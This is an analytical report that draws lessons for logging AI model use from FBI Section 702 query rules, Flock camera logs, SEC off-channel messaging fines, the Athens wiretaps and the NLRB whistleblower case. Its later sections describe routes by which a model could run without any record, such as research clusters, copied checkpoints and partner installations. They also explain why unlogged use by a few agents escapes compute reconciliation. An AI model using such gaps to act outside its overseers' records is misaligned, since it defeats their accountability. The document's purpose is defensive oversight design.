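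Flock changed the logs in December 2025. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police officer who said, in reply to a records request, that the logs shared across the network no longer include officers' names, licence plates or vehicle descriptions. He said Flock's reasons were officer safety and protecting active investigations. His force had reviewed its sharing and cut off all access from other states. Flock also replaced the free-text reason with a drop-down list. The site claims that Flock doesn't log searches its software flags as problematic, so an officer can try again with another reason.

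Flock's worry about investigations is reasonable, because a published plate could warn a suspect. But a police force that shares its cameras can now check much less. If an officer elsewhere looked up the same car 40 times, the network log would no longer connect those searches to one person or one plate. A fixed code for each officer and each plate would have kept the pattern visible without revealing the officer's identity or the plate number.

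The drop-down list stops officers from entering vague reasons such as "inv", but it also stops them from entering candid ones. An officer who would once have typed "protest" now picks an approved category, so EFF could not have found his search by its wording. The FBI had already tried a drop-down list and abandoned it.

### FBI searches for Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue under a court order from March 2026 for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search the collected communications for an American's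 name, phone number or email address. A lawful search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts that make finding it likely, and avoid retrieving unnecessary material.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules each year. In 2018 it found that the FBI had broken them so often that its procedures violated both the statute and the Constitution. Part of the problem was that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), did not require staff to record why they were searching for an American. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes what happened next.

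From 2019, FBI staff had to give a reason before they could read search results, but they could pick it from a list. Improper searches continued. Staff ran one batch search on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and another on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also searched for members of Congress. A court opinion of April 2022 mentions over 278,000 improper searches, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. The court doubted that choosing from a list amounted to a written statement of facts, so in autumn 2021 the FBI began requiring staff to write the reason themselves.

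Some staff then found ways to read the results without entering a reason. In September 2023 the FBI began asking for the reason before the search, which closed those routes. Before that change, one employee had avoided the question by labelling a search for an American as a search for a foreigner. The software still relies on the user to say which kind of search it is. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and the FBI decided to accept only lawyers. The Justice Department's National Security Division had to audit every search labelled as a search for an American.

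The share of searches reviewed by the division that failed the legal test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year to April 2025. In that last year, the division examined 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 that broke some rule. Of those, 68 failed the legal test, including 37 with typing errors and 18 in which the user lacked sufficient facts.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the written reason probably helped, by making staff consider the rules and by giving auditors something to examine. It doesn't estimate how much, since the FBI changed its training, software and penalties over the same few years. The drop-down list seems to have done little. An FBI audit of searches from April 2020 to March 2021, when the list was in use, found that only 82% met the standard. Compliance was 96% from July 2021 to March 2022, but the FBI introduced free-text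 reasons and other reforms partway through that period.

### Why the number of searches fell

The number of searches for Americans fell even more sharply than the error rate, according to figures from the inspector general's office, which run to 2024. Searches then rose 35% in 2025, according to Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Year to November | Estimated searches for Americans | Changes during the year |
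|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Drop-down reasons already in use |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Very large batches for one cyber investigation; new default setting and approval of large batches from summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Free-text reasons in use; approval of sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for negligent searches; reason required before the search |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyer's approval for nearly every search |
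| 2025 | 7,413 | Filter searches recorded, from some point in the year |

The largest drop in searches followed a change to a software default and had little to do with stated reasons. Until mid-2021, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and many staff searched it without meaning to. The FBI then made users opt in, which the court called the "only apparent explanation" for the steep fall over the next three months. The 2021 figure also exaggerates the drop, because most of that year's increase came from a single investigation into foreign hackers. Measured from 2020 to 2022, the drop was still 86%.

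Published figures differ partly because searches have been counted in different ways. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* notes that the FBI first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for the next year, then switched to a method that gives lower numbers. The table seems to use the newer method throughout, so the switch can't explain the drops within it. The counting method does matter when comparing sources, because the 9,089 searches that the division reviewed may include repeats, while the 5,518 in the table don't.

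The later falls look more like deterrence. The number of searches fell by 90% in the year when lawyers had to start approving them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a federal privacy board made the same inference in a 2026 staff report, but also worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper searches. Witnesses told the inspector general's office that colleagues disliked the paperwork and repeated audits, and feared what they called "FISA jail". None of those interviewed said they held back themselves.

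The penalties were lighter than that nickname suggests. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Fear of a review may have deterred people more than its usual outcome did, or the paperwork alone may have been enough to put them off.

The share of agents' searches that returned any Section 702 data fell from 38% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. If agents had mainly given up their weakest searches, that share would probably have risen. This is only weak evidence, because a proper search can easily return nothing and no breakdown of the searches agents stopped making has been published.

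### A filter that the log left out

Part of the fall could also be due to agents reaching the same messages by a route that nobody counted. An agent who opened a foreign target's messages in the FBI's main system could list the people the target had written to, select an American, and read only that person's messages. The result was much the same as searching for the American by name, but the system did not require a reason or a lawyer's approval, and it kept no record of the selection.

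The National Security Division learned of this filter around August 2024. It concluded that using the filter counted as a search, told the court, and had the FBI turn it off in early 2025. The FBI later restored it with the usual questions and records. The division thought most filter searches would probably have been lawful, because each one narrowed results from a search the agent had already made, but it could not check because there was no historical data.

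The extra rules exist because the agent is singling out an American, and the filter made that easy. The software's designers understandably did not treat a filter as a search, since she could already read everything on her screen. It's unclear how long staff had used the filter, or whether anyone chose it to avoid the paperwork. Recorded searches rose in 2025, which may be because the FBI had begun to count filter searches, but the FBI and the division had also been encouraging staff to run proper searches.

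The problem apparently involved more than one tool. On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the program for a year, but the judge objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says press reports describe a second FBI filter, similar to the one the division had shut down. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters and that the Justice Department appealed. The ruling was still secret in late October, more than a month after the legal deadline for publishing it or a summary, so these accounts come from press reports and from senators who have criticised the program.

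Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet reported that the FBI's searches for information about Americans were 98.9% compliant. That may well be true of the logged searches, but the figure leaves out any search the system didn't record, however improper. An AI company could make the same mistake by logging every question staff ask a model but not their searches through transcripts of other people's sessions.

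### Making a purpose checkable

A declared purpose is worth more if someone can compare it with evidence that the user did not write. If the user gives a case number, software can check whether the case exists, whether it was open that day, whether the officer was assigned to it and whether the plate appears in the file. An officer who uses a real case number to look up his ex-wife's car will fail the last check unless he also adds her plate to the file. He would then have put a false lead in a document that his colleagues and a defence lawyer may read. For a test engineer at an AI company, the test plan would serve as the case file.

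The FBI's approval system is weak because its software asks the user to type the name of the lawyer who approved the search and the date, so the approval is itself something the user declares. In the year to April 2025, 49 searches that met the legal test went ahead without the required approval, though 23 came in the first two months of the rule. In other cases a lawyer approved a search, but the user then misspelled the term or left out an agreed limit. Software that compared the approved search with the one about to run could have stopped these errors. An AI company could have the approver digitally sign the model version, safeguard settings and computing power, and let the session start only if it matches what was signed.

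Searches for politicians or journalists need the consent of the FBI's deputy director, and the law bars political appointees from approving them. Paul Abbate, who held that post until January 2025, said he had refused several requests. The FBI keeps no record of refusals, so it could not say what those requests were. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended keeping one and suggested a spreadsheet would do. The FBI answered that this would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general's office has the better argument, because someone who is refused may try another approver or reword the request. An AI company should log refused requests for the same reason.

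Random follow-up works only if reviewers can keep up. The National Security Division's 9,089 searches come to about 175 a week, so the division could read every one and email the user if something was unclear. It also samples searches for foreigners, which need no written reason. By the time it asks about them, users sometimes can't remember why they searched. At least one FBI office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval even for those searches. Its staff told the inspector general's office that they liked having a record to protect them and that the burden on the lawyers was not unreasonable.

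The division has no direct access to the FBI's search systems and works from logs that the FBI sends it. Those logs could not have revealed the filter because they did not record its use. The division's lawyers have spotted such problems while watching FBI staff during office reviews and training sessions. An outside auditor of an AI company would also need to sit beside a researcher from time to time to see which of her actions produce a log entry.

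## Messages outside the archive at banks and brokers

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, must keep their staff's business messages in an archive that resists tampering. Many of the largest firms had such archives but still lost a great deal of evidence, because their staff discussed business on personal phones. This included bankers, traders and the managers who were supposed to prevent it.

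### What a broker must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has two main rules on record-keeping. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a firm must create, such as a daily record of every purchase and sale. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must preserve those records and other business papers, including messages. The government's online text, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, gives at least six years for daily trading records and three for messages. The firm must keep every message it sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal ones. *Books and Records*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, gives emails, instant messages, texts and chat messages as examples.

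In 1997 the SEC let brokers keep these records electronically, provided that nobody could rewrite or erase them. At the time this mostly meant optical disks such as CD-ROMs, but the SEC later accepted software that blocks any change until the retention period ends. Such *write-once* storage is meant to prevent deletions, which a hash chain only reveals.

Firms complained that they were running a second system only for the regulator. Their working systems changed with every trade, while the write-once copies were snapshots that were hard to search. The SEC (2022) acknowledged that its staff seldom asked for the write-once copy unless they suspected that someone had altered a record. The rarity of these requests is a weak reason to stop keeping the copy, because it matters most when tampering is suspected.

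In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative, the *audit trail*, which lets a firm change or delete a record if its system logs when each change or deletion happened and who made it, and can re-create the original. Some industry groups wanted a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls", but the SEC refused because it wanted a result it could test. An auditor could test an AI company's access log the same way, by having someone alter a dummy entry and then asking for the original.

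The audit trail has weaknesses that would matter more at an AI company. The firm keeps the trail, and the rule does not require it to give a hash to anyone outside. The SEC also requires firms to identify who changed a record only "if applicable", because software often makes the change. In a log that mostly records the actions of AI agents, that exception could cover most of the entries.

The rule requires systems to verify the "completeness and accuracy" of the way they store records. But the SEC explains that this check ensures that the system fully captures each record somebody adds. If a banker texts a client from her own phone and nobody adds the text to the archive, the check doesn't detect that it's missing.

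### Who besides the firm can produce the records

An archive is of little use to investigators if only the people under investigation can open it. A broker that stored its records only electronically therefore used to need an independent outside party with access to the system. That party promised in writing to give regulators the records if the broker failed to, as FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) explains.

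The 2022 amendments let a firm name one of its own senior executives instead. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the executive can appoint up to two employees as substitutes and up to three specialists to help. Firms had argued that outside access needlessly exposed client information to leaks and cyberattacks. NCC Group, a security company, replied that an independent route to the records gives a firm a reason to cooperate from the start.

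An executive's promise to hand over the records may be good enough when the suspect is a trader several levels below him. An AI company that wants to be able to investigate its chief executive should not copy this option, because the executive who made the promise would report to the suspect.

A company that stores a broker's records must also promise the SEC access to them. Since 2022, a cloud provider can instead promise only to help with an examination as far as it can and not to obstruct it. This option is available only if the broker can reach its records without the provider's help, so a provider that has to decrypt them first does not qualify. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, wants the SEC to drop both promises because some cloud companies refuse to give them.

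### JPMorgan, and then everyone else

In December 2021 JPMorgan's broker-dealer admitted that its employees had often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm preserved none of these messages. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021) says staff did not hide the practice within the firm. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job was to enforce the firm's policy on such messages, also used their own phones for business messages.

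JPMorgan also paid $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives (CFTC (2021)). The bank earned about $48 billion that year, so the two penalties together equaled about a day and a half of profit. The broker-dealer accepted a censure and agreed to hire a consultant to review how it retained messages from personal devices and dealt with employees who broke the rules.

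During those three years, the SEC sent the firm subpoenas and document requests in numerous other investigations, and the firm frequently answered them without searching its employees' phones. An investigator could therefore have received genuine messages from an intact archive and been unable to tell, from the archive alone, that other parts of the conversation were on those phones.

The SEC opened investigations into other firms and encouraged them to report their own failures. In the next large round, firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of staff, including senior and junior investment bankers and traders. This let investigators see business messages that were missing from the archives. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms. It had found failures at every firm, by staff at levels up to senior executive. On the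 same day the CFTC announced more than $710 million in penalties against 11 financial institutions.

Sampling phones is much more likely to reveal a widespread habit than a single offender. If a tenth of a firm's staff text about business, a random sample of 30 phones has a 96% chance of including at least one of theirs. If only one person in a firm of 1,000 does it, the chance is 3%.

Estimates of the total fines differ. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, cites SIFMA's figures of more than 100 firms and $2.2 billion for the SEC's campaign. *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, from the law firm Sidley, gives over $1.1 billion for the SEC and FINRA together from 2022. The lower figure matches the September 2022 round alone, and the SEC went on fining firms after that. In 2024 Raymond James agreed to pay $50 million and RBC Capital Markets $45 million, according to The Bond Buyer. In January 2025 twelve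 firms, including Apollo, KKR and Schwab, agreed to pay a combined $63.1 million (AltsWire). The higher figure is therefore more plausible as a total. It excludes the CFTC's penalties, and those announced in December 2021 and September 2022 add at least $785 million.

### Penalties without a proven victim

The industry mainly complains that the SEC punished firms for missing records without showing that any customer had lost money. *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), from the investment funds' trade association ICI, calls the penalties against asset managers "vastly disproportionate". SIFMA says the SEC came close to imposing strict liability, under which a firm is at fault for a missing message however hard it tried to capture it.

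Firms also say they could not tell which messages to keep. Sidley notes that the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 and that nobody has ever defined it. A text that says "running ten minutes late for the client" is about business in one sense, but it would probably be of little use to an investigator. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) claims that firms keep far too much as a result, at extraordinary cost. Its evidence comes from "small informal surveys" of firms that would benefit from a narrower rule.

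The regulators answered that missing messages damage other cases. The SEC said JPMorgan's record-keeping failures had hindered several investigations and deprived SEC staff of evidence for long periods, sometimes permanently. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, pointed to the 2013 foreign exchange scandal, in which traders had used unofficial channels.

The regulators seem right in principle to punish firms for missing messages without having to prove harm. The SEC would often need the missing messages to prove it, and a firm that lost incriminating texts would do better than one that kept them. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly when it did not require the Finnish nurse to prove who had read her file. But it does not follow that most of the lost texts mattered, or that the fines had to be so large. In its announcement about JPMorgan, the SEC did not name a fraud that went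 unpunished because of the missing texts.

The argument that the rule is too vague to enforce has had little success in court. Choe and Patrone (2026) describe an Illinois case in which the SEC accused Arete Wealth Management and others of securities fraud and of failing to keep messages. The judge threw out parts of the fraud claims but let the record-keeping claims go ahead. He was not persuaded by evidence of common industry practice or by some SEC commissioners' dislike of the rule.

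### A new chair and the same rule

Enforcement changed much faster than the rule. Paul Atkins became chair of the SEC in April 2025. That October he told SIFMA's annual meeting that the agency's handling of these cases was "not the way a regulator should act" (ThinkAdvisor (2025)), and he repeated the criticism at FINRA's conference in May 2026. AltsWire reported after the change of leadership that enforcement had slowed considerably and that the SEC's latest settlements were still those from January 2025.

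By July 2026 the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, and Sidley notes that it labelled both "deregulatory". One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such" for broker-dealers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Corso (2026) reported on 30 November, in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, that the SEC had told the White House it might soon propose lighter duties for investment advisers, who come under a separate rule.

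In April 2025, CFTC staff said they would refer supervision and compliance failures to the enforcement division only if the failures were material.

FINRA has continued its enforcement. It fined Ally in October 2025 (InvestmentNews, *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*, 2025), and ten months later *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026) described its priorities as unchanged.

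Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* views the campaign more favorably than Atkins does, and credits it with making firms work harder on their records. That is plausible, given the size of the penalties. But it is easier to show that firms bought archiving software and rewrote their policies than that their staff stopped texting, and firms now have less reason to fear being caught.

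Enforcement of an AI company's logging requirement could lapse in the same way if a new regulator or board kept the requirement but stopped asking about gaps. Having more than one body with the power to punish helps, as FINRA's persistence suggests, provided that the same person does not appoint them all.

### The archive that a hacker opened

Banks and brokers can bring phone messages back under record-keeping rules by giving staff a version of their usual app that sends a copy of every message to an archive. TeleMessage, owned by the American archiving company Smarsh, sold such versions of WhatsApp, Signal and other apps. Its customers included financial firms and parts of the US government, which has its own record-keeping duties.

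On 30 April 2025 a Reuters photographer photographed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using TeleMessage's version of Signal at a cabinet meeting. Within days the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into TeleMessage's systems and stolen customer data, including the contents of some messages. The hacker said the break-in took about 20 minutes. The stolen data included material connected to US Customs and Border Protection and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but not the messages of Waltz or other cabinet members. Smarsh suspended TeleMessage's services.

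Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. TeleMessage's version made an extra copy for the archive. The company advertised encryption all the way to the customer's archive, but the journalist Micah Lee examined the software and found that TeleMessage's server could decrypt the copies. Officials who used the product to comply with record-keeping rules therefore made their conversations easier to steal.

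Reuters later reviewed leaked data from the breach and identified more than 60 government users, including disaster responders, diplomatic staff and members of the Secret Service. Many of the messages were fragments, but a list of who was talking to whom, and when, would still interest a foreign intelligence service.

So the brokers had a point when they warned that outside access to their archives created a security risk. If an AI company's access log holds only hashes of transcripts, a thief won't get the conversations, but the other fields would still be worth stealing. The company could encrypt the entries and keep the key away from the firm that stores them, but an investigator would then depend on whoever held the key. If the chief executive's staff held it, encryption would help protect the log from hackers but would also let the company's leadership keep investigators from reading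 it.

### From phones to models

Bankers could discuss a bond sale over WhatsApp on their own phones, and their banks could not block the messages. An AI developer is better placed because it controls the weights and chips that an unreleased model needs. It can refuse to run the model without a record, although an insider with the weights may have technical ways around that.

The developer can also avoid the argument over "business as such". A broker has to decide what a message is about before it knows whether to keep it. A developer can instead log every session with a listed model, whether the user asks about missile guidance or a birthday speech. Applying Anthropic's phrase "development activities" would require a judgement much like the brokers'. Logging by model would capture many trivial sessions, but an entry of eight short fields takes very little storage.

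The managers' behaviour is harder to fix with software. A junior banker whose managing director texts her about a deal will probably text back, and she is unlikely to report him for it. Supervisors were supposed to enforce the rule, but once they had openly broken it themselves, they had a reason not to. If the head of research at an AI company has an unlogged cluster for urgent work, his staff will conclude that the logging rule doesn't apply to them either. Outside reviewers should therefore start with the most senior users rather than a random sample of everyone. With only a dozen or so people at the top, reviewers could check all of them and avoid the risk that a sample misses a lone offender.

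Reviewers would also need evidence from outside the log. The recipient of a text message may still have it after the sender's firm has lost it. A model session sometimes leaves evidence elsewhere too, such as a long analysis in a board paper, a block of new code or an unexplained rise in the data centre's chip use. If an executive had used a model every day for months and his entries stopped in the week of a takeover bid, a reviewer could ask how he had prepared for it. The gap might be because he was on holiday or his assistant did the work.

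Personal phones could weaken even a log that captured every session. An executive who wanted to stay out of the record could text an engineer and ask her to run the query for him. The log would accurately record the engineer's session but not the executive's request. A company could require engineers to name whoever requested a session. They would have some reason to comply, since the text on their phone might otherwise be the only proof that the idea was not theirs.

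## Ways a model can be run without a record

An AI company usually serves a model through a *gateway*, a program that receives each request, checks who sent it and passes it on. The gateway is a convenient place to keep an access log, but the log will be incomplete if anyone can reach the model another way. No hash chain or witness will reveal the gap. A phone company in Greece had the same problem with wiretaps, and a US government agency may have had it with its cloud accounts.

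### The phone taps in Athens

In March 2005 the head of Vodafone Greece told the government that someone had been tapping about 100 customers' mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, his wife and several ministers. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs what happened from testimony to parliament and technical documents.

Phone networks have a built-in function for lawful wiretaps. In Vodafone's Ericsson equipment, this function had two parts. Software in the switches that connect calls copied a conversation and sent the copy to the police. A separate management program let staff enter each court order and recorded the taps they requested. Ericsson sold the management program as an option, and Vodafone had not bought it. But an upgrade in early 2003 had installed the copying software anyway, so the network could tap calls without the program that would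 have recorded the taps.

Intruders added their own software to the switches in August 2004 and used the copying function directly. Nobody noticed for more than five months. In January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which triggered an automatic error report. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the rogue software.

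With both parts installed, an auditor can compare the taps that staff requested with the taps that are running. A tap that nobody requested is probably illegal. Vodafone had no list of requests. Even with one, the check might have failed, because the intruders kept their targets' numbers out of the switches' official list of taps. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest running such checks on a separate computer that rogue software in the switch cannot alter.

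Ericsson's investigators found the numbers in routine snapshots of the switches' memory, taken mainly to help a switch recover from faults. Much of the other evidence was gone. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days because billing data took priority for the disk space. Vodafone wiped the access logs on two servers during an upgrade, and destroyed its visitor books when a six-month retention period ended.

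In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible or whether an insider had helped. The podcast Darknet Diaries lists a later news story about a Greek arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent.

### Accounts at the National Labor Relations Board

The intruders in Athens wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code to tap phones without leaving a record, but a powerful person may only have to ask for an exemption from logging. In 2025 a whistleblower alleged that something like this had happened at the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes between employers and unions.

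Daniel Berulis, who worked in the agency's IT department, made his allegations in a sworn declaration attached to Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). He said staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, arrived in early March and required accounts with almost unlimited power over the agency's cloud systems. The agency's own administrators had to give a reason and get approval each time they wanted high-level access, and they could hold the strongest role open to Berulis for an hour at most. He said the suggestion that DOGE use the agency's narrower accounts for auditors "was not open to discussion".

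According to Berulis, an assistant chief information officer told him by phone about an instruction to make no logs or records of the new accounts. He therefore heard about the instruction second-hand, and it covered the creation of the accounts, not what the visitors did with them. But he also explained that accounts this powerful can restrict or remove logs, so the visitors could have kept their own actions from being recorded or deleted the records afterward.

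Over the following days he found missing records, monitoring tools that someone had switched off, and signs that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the agency's case system. Because of the gaps in the logs, nobody could prove what that data contained. He described his findings as red flags that somebody should investigate and did not claim they were conclusive.

The agency's spokesman told NPR (2025) that DOGE had neither requested nor received access and that an internal investigation had found no breach. A White House spokeswoman said DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent". NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reports that internal documents corroborated Berulis's account and that 11 technical experts reviewed it.

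Later findings have not settled the matter. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the agency. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that they asked for access to seven personnel systems but, according to agency officials, never collected their laptops. GAO found no sign-ins to their main network accounts. Officials also told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day after Berulis signed his declaration. GAO did not examine March, the period he described, because the agency's inspector general was already investigating it. FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* (2025) reports that the agency confirmed that investigation in May 2025. It was still open in July 2026.

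The agency had also deleted the pair's accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so GAO could not verify what those accounts had allowed them to do. Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) describes this as losing the record of what DOGE accessed. That seems too strong for April to July, because the two staff would have reached those systems through their main accounts, whose sign-in logs survived. Still, an AI company should keep each account's permission history for as long as it keeps the access log, even after deleting the account.

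### Where a model can run

An AI developer runs its models in several places, and cloud companies and governments may run them elsewhere. The table shows typical arrangements, which vary between companies.

| Where the model runs | Who could write a record | Who could switch it off | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The team running the public gateway | That team, or an executive who instructs it | Billing staff, because invoices depend on the same counts |
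| Internal chat and coding tools | The team running the internal gateway | That team, or an executive | Security staff who expect a steady flow of entries |
| Evaluation and training clusters | Operators of the software that assigns chips to jobs | Cluster administrators | Researchers waiting for chips, or whoever reads the data centre's meters |
| Fine-tuned copies and checkpoints | Administrators of the storage that holds the weights | The same administrators | Often nobody, because staff copy weights routinely |
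| Weights held by a cloud partner | The partner | The partner's administrators | The developer, if its fees depend on use or it can audit the partner |
| Isolated government installation | The agency | The agency's administrators, on orders from above | Inspectors with security clearance, but probably not the supplier |

Records of customers' requests are probably the most complete, because a company needs them to bill its customers. It doesn't bill employees, so a missing entry for one loses the company no money and its accountants have no reason to look for it. Customer records can still name the wrong person. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through access meant for a contractor. A gateway would presumably have recorded the group's requests under the contractor's name.

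People on a research cluster can run their own software, and OpenAI's Control Room records a researcher's job only if it uses the company's shared inference engine. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic has adopted binary allowlisting, under which a machine runs only approved programs. This could stop someone from running the weights on unapproved software, but it is harder to apply strictly on a research cluster, where people write new programs all day and somebody would have to approve them.

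A company training a model quickly accumulates copies of its weights. A *checkpoint* is a copy saved partway through training, mainly to resume after a fault, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Researchers also make altered versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models trained to misbehave, for research on cheating or hidden abilities, and models given extra training on subjects such as biology, to find out how dangerous they could become. It warns that a company may never evaluate some of these versions because it does not intend to release them.

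Logging every session with a listed model can miss new copies, because a copy that someone made this morning may not be on the list. Model names are also an unreliable guide to which version was run. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 appears to group altered versions under the original model's name, so one name could cover both a version that refuses dangerous requests and one that doesn't. A developer could have its storage system automatically list every new file of weights and the file it came from. The hash of the weights in each log entry would then identify the exact copy.

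Once a copy of the model is on another organisation's machines, the developer depends on that organisation to record any use of it. A cloud partner that sells access to the model may report only totals. If the developer earns a share of each sale, it has a reason to check those totals, but use by the partner's own staff may not produce a sale. The developer could include terms in the contract that require the partner to log such use and allow the developer to inspect the machines.

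A government may isolate its installation of a model from outside networks to protect its secrets, which also stops the supplier from seeing how anyone uses the model. The agency then keeps the record itself, and its head could order an exemption from logging like the one Berulis alleged. An inspector general could still investigate, though the inquiry at the labour board had been open for at least 14 months by July 2026. Even an honest agency can fail to record some uses if its software does not count them as uses, as happened with the FBI's filter searches.

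US state laws do little to help outsiders find out which ways of running a model a company records. Transformer reports that California's law and New York's forthcoming one require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but do not specify what the description must contain. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. An auditor could presumably check whether a company logs every cluster, but only if the company's plan promises to do so.

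### Comparing computing use with the log

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records of the same activity that come from different sources. Even a tiny discrepancy between them can expose a serious intrusion. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, a network administrator in California, investigated an accounting error of 75 cents. The error led him to a hacker who was selling US defence secrets to the KGB, though Prevelakis and Spinellis say the search took ten months.

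Berulis also found that the labour board's cloud billing rates had risen 8% in a month, although the report listed no new resources. He thought someone might have created an expensive resource, used it and quickly removed it, or moved existing resources to a more expensive setting without approval. A cloud bill is useful evidence because the customer's administrators do not write it, but it is coarse, and he could not tell from the 8% increase who had used which resources.

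An AI company could check its access log against the activity of its chips. It would need to measure that activity using a source that the model's users cannot edit, such as electricity meters or counters that a separate team runs. It would then estimate how much computing the logged sessions should have needed, subtract that from the measured total, and look for an explanation of the remainder.

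Suppose a cluster runs at its full capacity of 1 billion tokens (fragments of text) an hour, and the log accounts for all but 0.5% of its output.

- The missing output is 1,000,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000,000 tokens an hour.
- An agent that produces 50 tokens a second produces 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 tokens an hour.
- The missing output is therefore enough for 5,000,000 ÷ 180,000 ≈ 28 agents working continuously.

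A log that is 99.5% complete could still miss 28 agents working day and night, and they could do a great deal of work for an executive who wanted to keep a project secret.

The gap could also have an innocent cause. A chip's output depends on the size of the model, the length of the prompts and how many requests it handles at once, so any estimate of the chip time the logged sessions needed will be slightly wrong. A job may crash after using the chips but before reporting its output. If the clocks on the meter and the log disagree, a job can fall into different hours in the two records. The company could count chip-hours instead of tokens, which is simpler, but that count doesn't distinguish a reserved but idle chip from one working at full speed.

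### Why a few people's use is hard to find

Suppose measurement error makes the hourly gap vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the cluster's output. If the errors are independent from hour to hour, averaging over n hours reduces the standard deviation to 0.5% ÷ √n. The table shows how long different unlogged uses would have to continue before the average gap they caused reached three standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a signal seriously.

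| Unlogged use | Share of the cluster's capacity | Time needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Training run on a tenth of the chips | 10% | Under an hour |
| 28 agents, continuously | 0.5% | 9 hours |
| One agent, continuously | 0.018% | About 290 days |
| One agent, for one hour | 0.018% for that hour | Never, by this method |

Even these times are too short, because some errors do not average out. A meter that is always wrong by 0.1% would hide a single agent's signal however long the company waited.

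Reconciliation across a whole cluster therefore works much better for finding a secret training run than for finding an executive asking for advice. The training run would also occupy chips that other researchers want, perhaps for weeks. But the amount of computing a session uses is a bad measure of the harm it can do. The test engineer's session in the sample entry, which ran with the model's refusals switched off, used 192 chip-hours, or about 0.01% of the week's total on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

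Checking each server separately makes small uses much easier to find. If those 10,000 chips sit in 1,250 servers of eight, each server can produce 800,000 tokens an hour. One agent's output is 0.018% of the cluster's capacity but 22.5% of a single server's. A private copy of a large model is even easier to notice, because its weights take up the memory of several chips for as long as it is loaded, even if the user asks only one question. The company can look for servers that were busy when no job was on record.

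The company can also test its reconciliation by having someone outside the team that does it run a few unlogged sessions of known size and see which ones the team finds. The results would show the board roughly how small an unlogged use the company could detect, which is more informative than a claim that the log is 99.5% complete.

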